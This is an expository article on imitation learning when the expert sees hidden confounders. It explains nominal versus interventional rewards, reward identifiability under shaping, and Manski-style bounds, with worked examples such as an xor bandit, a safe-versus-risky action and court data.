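# Bounding rewards from confounded behaviour data, and what the bounds guarantee for imitation

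## Learning from an expert who sees more than the record shows

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the imitator learns a task from records of an expert doing it. These records, called demonstrations, list the situations the expert met and the actions the expert took, usually without a score for how well the actions worked. Engineers use this method when a score is hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng (2004) use the example of highway driving in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane and distance from pedestrians. Abbeel and Ng, though competent drivers, did not believe they could confidently state how much weight each factor should get.

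Most imitation learning methods assume that the imitator sees whatever the expert saw. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) describes a case where it does not, in which a program learns when to accelerate and slow down from drone footage of highway traffic. The drone data include each car's position and velocity but not the tail light of the car in front, which the drivers were also watching. A program fitted to these data can learn how often drivers brake at a given distance and speed, but not which of those occasions called for braking.

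The tail light is an unobserved confounder, meaning a cause missing from the data that affects both the expert's action and its outcome. If drivers reacted to a light that had no bearing on how well the drive went, leaving it out of the record would do no harm. In *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ask what an imitator can still guarantee when it cannot rule out such confounders. The answer depends on what can be learned from the records about the reward an action would earn if the imitator chose it instead of the expert.

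### States, policies and return

Ruan and colleagues work with Markov decision processes, the usual model of a task that unfolds in steps. At step t the agent is in a recorded state S_t, takes an action X_t, earns a reward Y_t between 0 and 1, and moves to a new state S_{t+1}. A hidden cause U_t also affects the reward and the next state. U_t is drawn afresh at every step, independently of everything before, so the past affects the future only through the present state.

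A policy π(x|s) gives the probability of taking action x in state s, and the imitator is limited to policies of this form. The expert also sees U_t and can choose a different action for each of its values, but the demonstrations show only how often the expert took each action in each recorded state. This frequency is the propensity, P(x|s). Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to imitate, sets π(x|s) equal to P(x|s).

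The return is the sum of rewards Y₁ + γY₂ + γ²Y₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. To compare returns it helps to know how often a policy visits each state, with later visits discounted in the same way. This is the occupancy measure:

ρ_π(s) = Σ_t γ^(t−1) P_π(S_t = s), for t = 1, 2, 3, …

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a car alternates between two states, "near" and "far", starting near. The occupancy of "near" is 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + …, about 5.26, and that of "far" is 0.9 times as much, about 4.74. They add up to 10, which is 1/(1 − γ), the total for every policy. Multiplying ρ_π(s) by π(x|s) gives the discounted number of visits to the pair (s, x). The policy's expected return is the sum, over all pairs, of each pair's discounted visits times its average reward.

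An occupancy measure also determines the policy that produced it. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) relies on an earlier result that policies and occupancy measures correspond one to one. Dividing the occupancy of a state-action pair by the occupancy of its state gives the probability π(x|s), at least in states the policy reaches. Choosing a policy is therefore the same problem as choosing a feasible occupancy measure, but the second form is easier to analyse because the return is linear in the occupancy measure.

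### Seeing an action and imposing it

The average reward of an action can mean the average observed when the expert chose it or the average that would result from imposing it, and structural causal models make the difference exact. Such a model has a set of variables, a function that computes each variable from other variables and background noise, and a probability distribution for the noise. Without intervention, the model generates the observational distribution, from which the demonstrations come. An intervention, written do(x), replaces the function that normally produces X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. When an imitator follows a policy, a random draw from π(x|s), made without using U, replaces that function instead.

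Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, sort causal questions into three layers, called seeing, doing and imagining. In their example of a braking car, seeing covers what we can infer about the underlying state from an observation. Whether the car will avoid an accident if the driver brakes hard is a question about doing, and whether hard braking prevented an accident is a question about imagining. Imitation involves the first two layers, because the imitator learns from actions it observes and earns its reward from actions it takes itself.

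The two layers give two reward functions. The nominal reward R̃(s,x) = E[Y | s, x] is the average reward when the expert itself chose x in s. The interventional reward R(s,x) = E[Y | s, do(x)] is the average reward when someone imposes x in s regardless of the hidden cause. The expert's return adds up nominal rewards over the expert's visits, while the imitator's return adds up interventional rewards over the imitator's visits.

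### A two-action bandit

The smallest example in Ruan and colleagues shows how far apart the two can be. It is a bandit, a decision problem with one step and no state to observe. The hidden cause U is a fair coin with values 0 and 1. The action X is also 0 or 1, and the reward is X xor U, which is 1 when X and U differ and 0 when they agree. The expert sees the coin and always plays the opposite value.

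| Hidden coin U | Expert's action | Reward of playing 0 | Reward of playing 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The expert earns 1 every time. In the records, actions 0 and 1 each appear half the time, and nothing recorded explains the variation, so a clone chooses between them at random with equal probability. Because it chooses independently of U, its action differs from U half the time, and it earns 0.5 on average.

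The nominal reward of each action is 1, because the expert always chose the opposite of what the coin showed. The interventional reward of each action is 0.5, because an imposed action is equally likely to meet either face of the coin. Any mixture of the two actions also has an expected reward of 0.5, so a cleverer policy would not help. The clone reproduces how often the expert chose each action but loses the link between the action and U, which was the only thing that made the expert good.

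Zhang and colleagues report the same two numbers, 1 and 0.5, for a binary version of the highway. Let Z stand for the recorded positions and speeds, and let the tail light be L = Z xor U, where Z and U are independent fair coins. The driver chooses X = Z xor not-L, and the reward is Y = X xor Z xor L. Substituting for L cancels Z, leaving X = not-U and Y = X xor U. This is the same problem as the bandit, so recording Z, however precisely, does not help the imitator.

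Cloning can also fail because the record holds too much. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a program that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. The program learns to brake when the indicator is on, which fits the demonstrations but is useless on the road. De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving simulation by Wang and colleagues in which policies with access to the car's past path predicted the expert's actions better than policies without it, but drove little more than half as far. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) raises a related worry that a policy may learn from one hospital's records and then run in another where the devices are calibrated differently. In the dashboard case, unlike in the bandit, a good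 policy on the recorded inputs exists, and de Haan and colleagues find it by experiment or by questioning the expert.

### Causal consistency

Standard imitation methods avoid the trouble by assumption. Ruan and colleagues give the assumption the name causal consistency, and it has two parts, one for rewards and one for transitions. Write T(s,x,s′) for the probability of moving from s to s′ when someone imposes x, and T̃(s,x,s′) for the frequency of that move in the demonstrations after the expert chose x. Causal consistency requires

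R̃(s,x) = R(s,x) and T̃(s,x,s′) = T(s,x,s′)

for every state and action. (Their definition asks for the whole distribution of the reward to agree; for expected returns the averages are enough.) The assumption holds if, within each recorded state, the expert's choice has nothing to do with the hidden causes of the reward and of the next state. An expert who uses only the recorded state, perhaps adding some random variation, satisfies it. The xor bandit violates the first part as badly as its symmetry allows, with 1 on one side and 0.5 on the other.

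A table of states and actions cannot show whether causal consistency holds. An expert who chooses actions by tossing a coin leaves the same 50:50 record as one who responds to a coin that the record omits. The assumption therefore needs support from outside the data, such as a causal diagram that rules out the relevant hidden causes. If causal consistency fails for rewards, the demonstrations and the nominal reward together no longer determine R(s,x), but they still confine it to an interval.

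### The goal of imitation and the standard program

The imitator wants a policy whose expected return is at least the expert's:

E_π[Y₁ + γY₂ + γ²Y₃ + …] ≥ E[Y₁ + γY₂ + γ²Y₃ + …]

On the left the imitator acts, on the right the expert. Neither side is computable from demonstrations without rewards. What the imitator has in their place is a reward family 𝓡, the set of nominal reward functions it considers possible. The standard approach looks for a policy that holds up against the least favourable member of that set. Ruan and colleagues write it as

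ν* = min_π max_{R∈𝓡} Σ_{s,x} R(s,x) [P(x|s)ρ(s) − π(x|s)ρ_π(s)]

The product P(x|s)ρ(s) is the expert's discounted number of visits to the pair (s, x), which the imitator can get from the demonstrations. The product π(x|s)ρ_π(s) is the same quantity for the imitator. It depends on the transitions, which the imitator can estimate from the same demonstrations under causal consistency. Weighting the difference between the two products by R(s,x) and summing gives the expert's return minus the imitator's, if R is the true reward for both. Maximizing this sum over the rewards in 𝓡 gives the worst-case gap ν of the policy π, and minimizing ν over policies gives ν*. If ν* is zero or negative and 𝓡 contains the true reward, the policy that attains ν* does at least as well as the expert, and the imitator doesn't need to know which reward is the true one.

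Under causal consistency, the imitator can always match the expert by copying its propensities, π(x|s) = P(x|s). The imitator starts from the same distribution of states as the expert and, in each state, takes each action with the same probability. Its imposed actions affect transitions just as the expert's own actions did, so its second state has the same distribution as the expert's, and so does every later state. Its occupancy measure ρ_π therefore equals the expert's ρ, which makes the bracket zero at every pair, so the sum, and hence the gap, is zero for any R.

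If the family of rewards is wide enough, the imitator can guarantee doing at least as well as the expert only by matching the expert's visits. Suppose 𝓡 contains all functions with values between 0 and 1. The expert's and imitator's visits have the same total, so if they differ anywhere, the expert visits some state-action pair more often than the imitator does. The expert then does better under a reward of 1 at that pair and 0 elsewhere. With a smaller family, the imitator can depart from the expert's visits and possibly do better than the expert.

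### Three ways to solve it

The game would be unnecessary with unlimited data, because copying the propensities would be enough. But a clone trained on a finite sample makes small errors, which lead it into states the expert seldom visited. The records offer little guidance there, so the clone makes larger errors. Methods that compare visits over whole trajectories penalise that drift directly.

Abbeel and Ng shrink the family by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, such as whether the car has just collided or is in the middle lane. A policy's return is then the same weighted sum of its discounted feature totals. If those totals lie within a distance ε of the expert's, the two returns differ by at most ε for every weight vector whose absolute values add up to no more than 1. Their algorithm alternates between finding the weights under which the expert beats all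 the policies found so far by the widest margin and computing the best policy for those weights. It stops when the margin falls to ε. A suitable mixture of its policies then comes within ε of the expert, although the final weights may not be the true ones.

Syed and Schapire observed in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that, under a guarantee of this form, an apprentice that matches a mediocre expert will be nearly as good as the expert but also nearly as bad. They treat the problem as a zero-sum game in which one player picks the policy and the other picks the reward. They require the feature weights to be non-negative, which amounts to knowing in advance whether each feature is desirable. If some policy collects more of every feature than the expert does, it must earn more under any permitted reward, so the apprentice does better in the game by choosing that policy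 than by matching the expert. In the notation above, ν* is then negative.

They also prove that ν* is never positive. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the order of play does not affect the value of the game, so we can assume the reward player commits first. The apprentice can then play an optimal policy for that reward, which does at least as well as the expert's policy.

Ho and Ermon removed the need for hand-picked features. Their starting point is a two-stage method that uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour, then runs ordinary reinforcement learning on that reward. (They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.) They show that, with no penalty on the complexity of the cost function, the two stages together return a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure. The inferred costs serve as Lagrange multipliers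 that make the policy's visits to each state-action pair equal the expert's. Exact equality is a poor target in a large environment, though, because a finite sample contains no visits to most pairs, and the imitator would have to avoid them all.

Their method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), replaces exact equality with a smooth measure of distance. A classifier D assigns each state-action pair a number between 0 and 1 and is trained to give high numbers to the imitator's pairs and low ones to the expert's. Training alternates between shifting the policy towards pairs that the classifier gives low numbers and retraining the classifier on the new policy's behaviour. For a fixed policy, the best classifier outputs the imitator's share of the combined visits to each pair, so it outputs one half everywhere once the occupancy measures agree. Up to a constant, the score of that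 best classifier is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero only when they coincide. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), a paper on imitation among several agents, still states GAIL in this form, with an optional bonus for randomness in the policy.

 As *Matching Multiple Experts* also notes, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is one choice among several, and the general recipe is to match state-action occupancy measures.

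Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid figure walk. On the harder physics tasks, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, regardless of the number of demonstrations. On the humanoid task, GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size, while behavioural cloning never passed 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, a reaching arm. The experts in these tests were policies that Ho and Ermon had trained on the tasks' true cost functions. Like the expert in their theory, these policies chose actions from the recorded state alone. The results therefore support occupancy matching where causal consistency holds, but the tests didn't cover cases where it fails.

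In the xor bandit, which has one step and no state, the program reduces to Σ_x R(x)[0.5 − π(x)]. The cloned 50:50 policy makes this zero for every R, so the program returns a gap of zero, which implies that the clone does as well as the expert. GAIL's classifier couldn't distinguish them either, since their actions have identical frequencies and its best output is one half for both. The true gap is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The error comes from using a single function R for both terms, when the expert's visits earn the nominal reward of 1 and the imitator's earn the interventional reward of 0.5. Syed and Schapire's proof fails at the same point, because an optimal policy is guaranteed to do at least as well as the expert only if the expert also chooses based on the recorded state.

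## Two separate reasons why behaviour does not determine the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the expert's behaviour, faces two problems. First, many rewards lead to the same behaviour, even if the expert acts only on the recorded state. Second, if the expert also reacts to a hidden cause, its behaviour can suggest the wrong reward. The second problem would remain even if the data included every reward the expert received.

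### Many rewards, one pattern of behaviour

Suppose someone adds a bonus to the reward each time the agent moves from a state s to a state s′. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that never changes which policy is best:

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The function Φ, called a potential, gives each state a number, and adding F to a reward is called potential shaping. Over a whole run, the discounted bonuses add up to [γΦ(S₂) − Φ(S₁)] + γ[γΦ(S₃) − Φ(S₂)] + …, where every term cancels except −Φ(S₁). This total depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not affect.

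In the example of the car that moves between "near" and "far", with γ = 0.9, suppose Φ is 1 at "far" and 0 at "near". Moving from near to far earns 0.9, moving back loses 1, staying far loses 0.1, and staying near earns nothing. A car that starts near and keeps going back and forth gains 0.9, then loses 0.9 × 1 after discounting, and every later round trip also cancels, so its total is zero. A car that starts near, moves to "far" and stays there gains 0.9 and then loses 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.9, so its total is also zero.

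Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also doesn't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues show that any other change may make a worse policy look best, unless we know more about the environment.

Demonstrations show how often the expert takes each action in a state, not just which action it favours. In the maximum-entropy model, a common choice in inverse reinforcement learning, these frequencies reflect how strongly the expert prefers each action. The model assumes that the expert takes action x in state s with probability proportional to exp Q(s,x), where Q(s,x) is the reward of x now plus the discounted value of what follows. Economists use a model called dynamic discrete choice, in which people always take the best option but each option's payoff includes a random shock that the observer doesn't see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves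 that the two models predict the same behaviour under a standard choice of shock distribution.

The frequencies narrow down the reward without settling it. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out how much remains open in the economists' model. As Kang states the result, with the transitions and the discount factor fixed, two rewards r₁ and r₂ produce the same choice probabilities if and only if some potential Φ satisfies

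r₁(s,x) − r₂(s,x) = Φ(s) − γ Σ_{s′} T(s,x,s′)Φ(s′)

for every state and action. The right-hand side is the shaping bonus averaged over the next state, with the sign of Φ reversed.

A short derivation shows where the freedom comes from. Let V(s) be the logarithm of the sum of exp Q(s,x) over all actions, which is the value of being in s under the maximum-entropy model. Then ln P(x|s) = Q(s,x) − V(s), and writing out Q gives

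r(s,x) = ln P(x|s) + V(s) − γ Σ_{s′} T(s,x,s′)V(s′)

The data give the propensities P and the transitions T, but not V. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that essentially any function of the state can be used as V, and that each choice gives a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly. Subtracting two such rewards gives the formula above, with Φ equal to the difference between the two V's. The simplest choice is V = 0, which makes the reward ln P(x|s). Rawat and Rust (2026) warn in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this reward fits any behaviour exactly but differs from the true reward.

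Two smaller gaps remain. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that behaviour gives no information about rewards in situations the expert never reaches. The scale of the reward is also undetermined unless we fix how noisy the expert's choices are, because doubling both the rewards and the noise leaves the predicted choice frequencies unchanged.

### When the potential matters

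An imitator can ignore the potential if it faces the same transitions and the same distribution of starting states as the expert. Shaping then adds −Φ(S₁) to both their returns, so the gap between them doesn't change. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly treats rewards that differ only by shaping as the same reward for a learner that has to do well against a set of possible rewards.

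The potential starts to matter when the transitions change. Suppose the true reward is zero everywhere, so the driver is indifferent between actions. When the car is near, braking takes it to "far" and coasting keeps it near. Shaping with the same Φ as before gives a table in which braking while near earns 0.9 and coasting earns nothing. As long as the brakes work, later losses cancel the gain. If the brakes fail and the car stays near, the table still gives 0.9 for every attempt, a discounted total of 9, and a learner that maximises this reward will brake forever. The original bonus would have been zero for a car that stays near, but the learner can't determine from behaviour alone how much of the 0.9 came from moving to "far" and how much from the act of braking.

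Rawat and Rust describe this problem in a simulated four-legged robot. Its controller, trained with GAIL, failed completely when the experimenters disabled two of the robot's legs, because the reward implied by GAIL's classifier depends on the transitions it was trained on. With a related method that learns the reward and the potential as separate terms, the robot found a new way to crawl. Kang shows that this separation is guaranteed only under demanding conditions, including deterministic transitions and a reward that depends only on the state.

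Economists usually fix the potential by assuming they know the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action. In a well-known model of bus engine replacement, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the analyst supplies its cost. Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", since a wrong anchor produces wrong rewards even when the model fits the behaviour perfectly. The brake example suggests that both views can hold, because a wrong anchor does no harm while the transitions stay the same, but predictions for a new environment require a correct one. Rawat and Rust credit Cao and colleagues with another solution, which is to observe the same agent in two environments whose transitions differ enough. This determines the agent's reward up to a constant.

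### What a hidden cause adds

Anchors and extra environments help with a reward that nobody recorded. A hidden cause U creates a different problem, which appears when we write the two kinds of average reward side by side:

R̃(s,x) = Σ_u P(u|s,x) E[Y | s,x,u]

R(s,x) = Σ_u P(u|s) E[Y | s,x,u]

Both formulas average the same payoffs over the values of U, but the nominal reward R̃ weights each value by how common it is among the occasions when the expert chose x, while the interventional reward R weights it by how common it is in state s overall. When these weights differ, recording the rewards more carefully improves only the estimate of R̃. For this reason, *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, a 2026 paper on data that do include rewards, warns that the observed average can be a misleading guide to what an intervention would earn.

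There are four cases, depending on whether the data include rewards and whether a confounder is present. The table assumes plenty of data and unconfounded transitions, although *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, also lets U affect the next state.

| Rewards in the record? | Confounder? | What the data give | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | R(s,x), equal to R̃(s,x), for actions the expert takes | Rewards of actions it never takes |
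| Yes | Yes | R̃(s,x) for actions the expert takes | R(s,x) |
| No | No | R(s,x) up to a potential, if the maximum-entropy model holds | The potential, and rewards in situations the expert never reaches |
| No | Yes | Only the propensities P(x\|s) | Both R̃(s,x) and R(s,x) |

Most demonstrations in this field belong in the last row, where neither remedy is enough alone. Recording rewards moves the problem to the second row, and ruling out confounders moves it to the third. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring how people choose routes and activities, lists both difficulties. It notes that when the data omit part of the state, the learned reward can reflect things other than preferences, such as beliefs and constraints. For example, if drivers avoid a street on days when it is closed and the data omit closures, the learned reward may suggest that they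 dislike the street.

### A safe action and a risky one

An invented one-step problem shows how wrong the inferred reward can be. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.6. A risky action gives a reward of 1 if the hidden cause U is 1 and 0 if U is 0, and U is 1 with probability 0.55. The expert sees U, so it takes the risky action when U is 1 and the safe action when U is 0. The recorded data therefore contain the risky action 55% of the time and the safe action 45%.

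From these frequencies, the maximum-entropy model gives the risky action a reward higher than the safe one's by ln(0.55/0.45), about 0.20. But an imitator that can't see U earns 0.55 on average from the risky action and 0.6 from the safe one, so the model ranks them in the wrong order. Shaping doesn't cause this error, because with no next state the potential adds the same constant to both actions and can't change their difference. Assuming more noise in the expert's choices would increase the 0.20 and assuming less would decrease it, but it would stay positive.

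The expert earns 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.82 on average. An imitator that maximises the inferred reward always takes the risky action and earns 0.55. A behavioural clone, which takes the risky action 55% of the time regardless of U, earns 0.5725. Always playing safe earns 0.6, the most any imitator can earn without seeing U.

The model fails because the frequencies show how often the risky action was better but not by how much. It was better by 0.4 in 55% of cases and worse by 0.6 in the other 45%, which averages to 0.22 − 0.27 = −0.05. If the safe action's reward were 0.5 instead, the expert would behave the same way, but the risky action would be better by 0.05 on average for someone who must choose without knowing which case applies. More demonstrations would not reveal which reward the safe action has.

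Recording rewards would reveal the safe action's reward, but it would make the risky action look even better. The risky action's recorded reward would always be 1, against 0.6 for the safe action, a nominal advantage of 0.4. The model's 0.20 matches neither this nor the interventional difference of −0.05. The recorded rewards do limit what the risky action's reward could be if the action were imposed, as the next section explains.

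The economists' model includes a hidden confounder. In Rawat and Rust's account, each action yields r(s,x) plus a shock that the decision maker sees before choosing, so the shock affects both the action and the payoff. The model can still recover differences between the average payoffs of imposed actions because it assumes that the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and a known scale. If the scale is 1, the shock to an action averages −ln P(x|s) on the occasions when the decision maker chooses it. This average is larger for rarely chosen actions because they need a larger shock to be chosen.

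For the 55:45 record, if the safe action's average reward is set to zero, the risky action's reward is 0.20. The shock averages 0.60 for the risky action when it is chosen and 0.80 for the safe action when it is chosen. Both actions therefore yield 0.80 on average when the expert picks them, while a clone that picks at random in the same proportions averages only 0.11. Under this explanation, the risky action is the better one to impose. Kang points out that we can't use records of states and actions to distinguish this explanation from the maximum-entropy one, in which the expert values randomness for its own sake and sees nothing hidden. Neither explanation is true in the safe-and-risky problem, since the expert doesn't randomise and the hidden cause has only two values.

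### Measuring what the record leaves out

When the data doesn't record rewards, the main sign of a hidden cause is that the expert acts differently in situations that look alike. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) ask how much hidden information would be needed to explain those differences. They imagine doctors who correctly give Treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and Treatment B to the rest. If the dataset omits blood pressure, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning may conclude that B has the higher reward and that a quarter of the doctors chose badly. It is just as plausible that the doctors were right and the data is incomplete. Benac and colleagues prefer this second explanation because they trust the doctors' decisions more than the completeness of the data.

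Their method first fits one reward to all the demonstrations using only the recorded states. It then freezes that reward and allows each trajectory (such as one patient's hospital stay) its own adjustments, which raise or lower the reward of particular actions in particular regions of the state space. A penalty keeps the adjustments few and small. The measure of missing information is the sum of the adjustments' absolute sizes, averaged over trajectories. Each adjustment counts once per trajectory, however many decisions it helps to explain.

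Benac and colleagues tested the method on three navigation tasks, a simulator of chemotherapy for brain tumours, and hospital data on the treatment of low blood pressure in intensive care. They used 500 expert trajectories for each navigation task and for the simulator. The hospital data cover 1,684 admissions and about 100,000 recorded steps from MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital. The researchers hid some variables in the simulator and the hospital data. The table shows how often the fitted policy matched the expert's action. For navigation, it counts only places where the hidden information matters.

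| Task | Hidden information or recorded variables | Match without adjustments | Match with adjustments | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | One hidden bit, one decision | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation | One hidden bit, two decisions | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation | Two hidden bits, two decisions | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Chemotherapy | All variables but one weak predictor | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
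| Chemotherapy | Time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Chemotherapy | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All 14 clinical variables and time | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The navigation results are the clearest test because the amount of hidden information is known. One hidden bit requires about the same adjustment whether it governs one decision or two, and two independent bits require more than twice as much. In intensive care, adding weak predictors to the record hardly changes the size of the adjustment, while adding all the clinical variables cuts it by more than half. The measure therefore reflects information relevant to the decision, regardless of the number of variables. Adjustment sizes are comparable only within a task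 because they depend on the scale of the reward and on how noisy the expert is assumed to be.

The hospital figures need more caution because the method has 120 adjustable numbers for each stay (30 regions times 4 actions), while a stay averages about 59 recorded steps. The penalty pushes most of those numbers towards zero, but the method still fits them to the same decisions they are then used to explain. A match of about 90% therefore measures fit and doesn't show that the adjustments correspond to anything the clinicians saw. If doctors simply disagreed with one another, the method would also count that variation as missing information.

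A large value gives an imitator reason to suspect that the expert acted on unrecorded information. It can't measure how much reward the imitator would lose by ignoring that information, because the method uses only actions. In the safe-and-risky problem, the value would be the same whether the safe action's reward was 0.5 or 0.6.

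## How confounded data confine the reward to an interval

Demonstrations that include rewards are easier to handle, so we start with them and remove the rewards later. We want to estimate the interventional reward R(s,x) when the expert chose x on only some of its visits to s.

### Filling in the missing rewards

Take every recorded visit to s and ask what x would have earned on it. On the visits when the expert chose x, the answer is the recorded reward. Imposing x there would have changed nothing, because the reward depends on the state, the action and the hidden cause U, and all three would have been the same. These visits are a share P(x|s) of the total, and their average reward is the nominal reward R̃(s,x). On the other visits nobody saw what x would have earned. Write M(s,x) for that missing average. Then

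R(s,x) = P(x|s) R̃(s,x) + [1 − P(x|s)] M(s,x)

Causal consistency for rewards amounts to assuming that M equals R̃, at least on average. Manski (1999), in *Treatment Choice under Ambiguity Induced by Inferential Problems*, points out that no data can refute this assumption, since M is never observed. Without it, all we know about M is that it is an average of rewards, so it lies somewhere in the range that rewards can take. If that range is 0 to 1, putting M = 0 and then M = 1 into the equation gives the natural bounds:

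R̃(s,x)P(x|s) ≤ R(s,x) ≤ R̃(s,x)P(x|s) + 1 − P(x|s)

To get the lower end of the interval, we assign a reward of 0 to every visit to s on which the expert took a different action, then average the rewards over all visits to s. For the upper end, we assign a reward of 1 instead.

The idea comes from economics. Manski (1989), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, showed that a known limit on an outcome gives a simple bound on its average when some of the outcomes are missing. Ruan and colleagues adapt their reward bounds from Manski (1990), in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*. For rewards between a and b, the version that Zhang and Bareinboim, in *Eligibility Traces for Confounding Robust Off-Policy Evaluation*, use is

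R̃(s,x)P(x|s) + a[1 − P(x|s)] ≤ R(s,x) ≤ R̃(s,x)P(x|s) + b[1 − P(x|s)]

If rewards have a floor but no ceiling, the upper end is infinite, but the lower end still holds.

### The two small examples

The table gives the intervals for the xor bandit and for the safe-and-risky problem of the previous section, with rewards between 0 and 1.

| Problem | Action | P | R̃ | Interval for R | True R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
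| Xor bandit | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Safe and risky | Risky | 0.55 | 1 | 0.55 to 1 | 0.55 |
| Safe and risky | Safe | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.27 to 0.82 | 0.6 |

In the xor bandit, the true reward is at the lower end of the interval. Whenever the expert avoids an action, that action would have earned 0, so M is 0. The same is true of the risky action, which the expert avoids exactly when it would pay nothing. But the safe action always pays 0.6, whether or not the expert chooses it, so its true reward is well inside the interval.

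The intervals for the safe and risky actions overlap, so we can't tell from the records which one is better to impose. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the intervals for any two actions always overlap or at least touch. This is because the lower end of one action's interval is at most that action's propensity, the upper end of the other's is at least 1 minus the other action's propensity, and the two propensities add up to at most 1. Without further assumptions, we can never conclude from records of this kind that one action is strictly better than another.

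Manski reaches the same conclusion from the difference between two treatments. He adds that a decision maker can still choose. One option is to pick the treatment with the highest lower bound, which protects against the worst case but isn't guaranteed to be optimal. Here that rule picks the risky action, whose lower bound is 0.55 against 0.27 for the safe action, although the safe action earns more.

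### Why the interval can't be shorter

Manski calls the bounds sharp, meaning that no narrower interval follows from the same data and the same reward range. One can show this by building, for any value in the interval, an environment that has that value and still produces the same data.

Suppose that at each step U determines which action the expert takes in each state, with frequencies equal to the recorded propensities. If the action played is the expert's choice, the reward is drawn at random from the rewards recorded for that state and action. If someone plays x when the expert would have done something else, the reward is a fixed amount c between 0 and 1. The expert always plays its own choice, so c never affects the records. Someone who imposes x earns R̃P + c(1 − P) on average, which covers the whole interval as c goes from 0 to 1.

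The construction lets us choose c separately for each action, so any combination of values inside the intervals can occur in a single environment. In particular, we can set every c to 0. An action then yields reward only when it matches what the expert would have done, and the rewards of all actions in all states are at the lower ends of their intervals simultaneously. Ruan and colleagues use an environment of this kind in their one-step example, and the xor bandit is another instance. The bounds alone therefore don't let an imitator protect itself by mixing two actions, as it could if a low reward for one forced a high reward for the other.

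### Why more demonstrations don't narrow it

For rewards between a and b, the interval has width (b − a)[1 − P(x|s)]. This width depends on how often the expert chose action x in state s, not on the number of demonstrations.

If the expert always takes x in s, the width is zero and R equals R̃, even if a hidden cause affects the reward, because every visit to s shows the reward for x. If the expert never takes x in s, the interval is the whole range from a to b. Zhang and Bareinboim use the same bounds for this case, where the data omit an action. With rewards from 0 to 1 and k actions, the widths for all the actions in a state add up to k − 1, so the average width is 0.5 with two actions and 0.9 with ten.

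A finite sample adds a different kind of error. The lower end for the risky action is the fraction of visits on which the expert took the risk. Its standard error is about 0.05 after 100 visits and 0.0005 after a million, but the interval stays 0.45 wide. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, distinguishes statistical inference, which deals with what a limited sample leaves uncertain, from identification, which deals with what would remain uncertain if the sample were unlimited. He considers identification the core problem of the social sciences, because larger samples sharpen the inferences researchers already make but don't allow new kinds.

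Court records show how large the remaining uncertainty can be. Tabarrok (2008), in *Manski Bounds*, works through data that Manski and Nagin analysed on 13,197 juvenile offenders in Utah in the early 1970s. Judges sent 11% of them to residential treatment. Of those, 77% reoffended within two years, against 59% of the others. The judges had probably noticed things about the offenders that the data omit, so they correspond to the expert. If not reoffending counts as a reward of 1, the nominal rewards are 0.23 for residential treatment and 0.41 for the alternative.

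From these rounded figures, the natural bounds put the reward of sending everyone to residential treatment between 0.03 and 0.92. The reward of sending nobody lies between 0.36 and 0.47, a much shorter interval because the judges chose not to send offenders there 89% of the time. Residential treatment could therefore cut the reoffending rate by about 55 percentage points or raise it by about 45. Without any data, the effect could range from a cut of 100 points to a rise of 100. Data from more than 13,000 cases halve that range but don't show whether treatment helps or harms.

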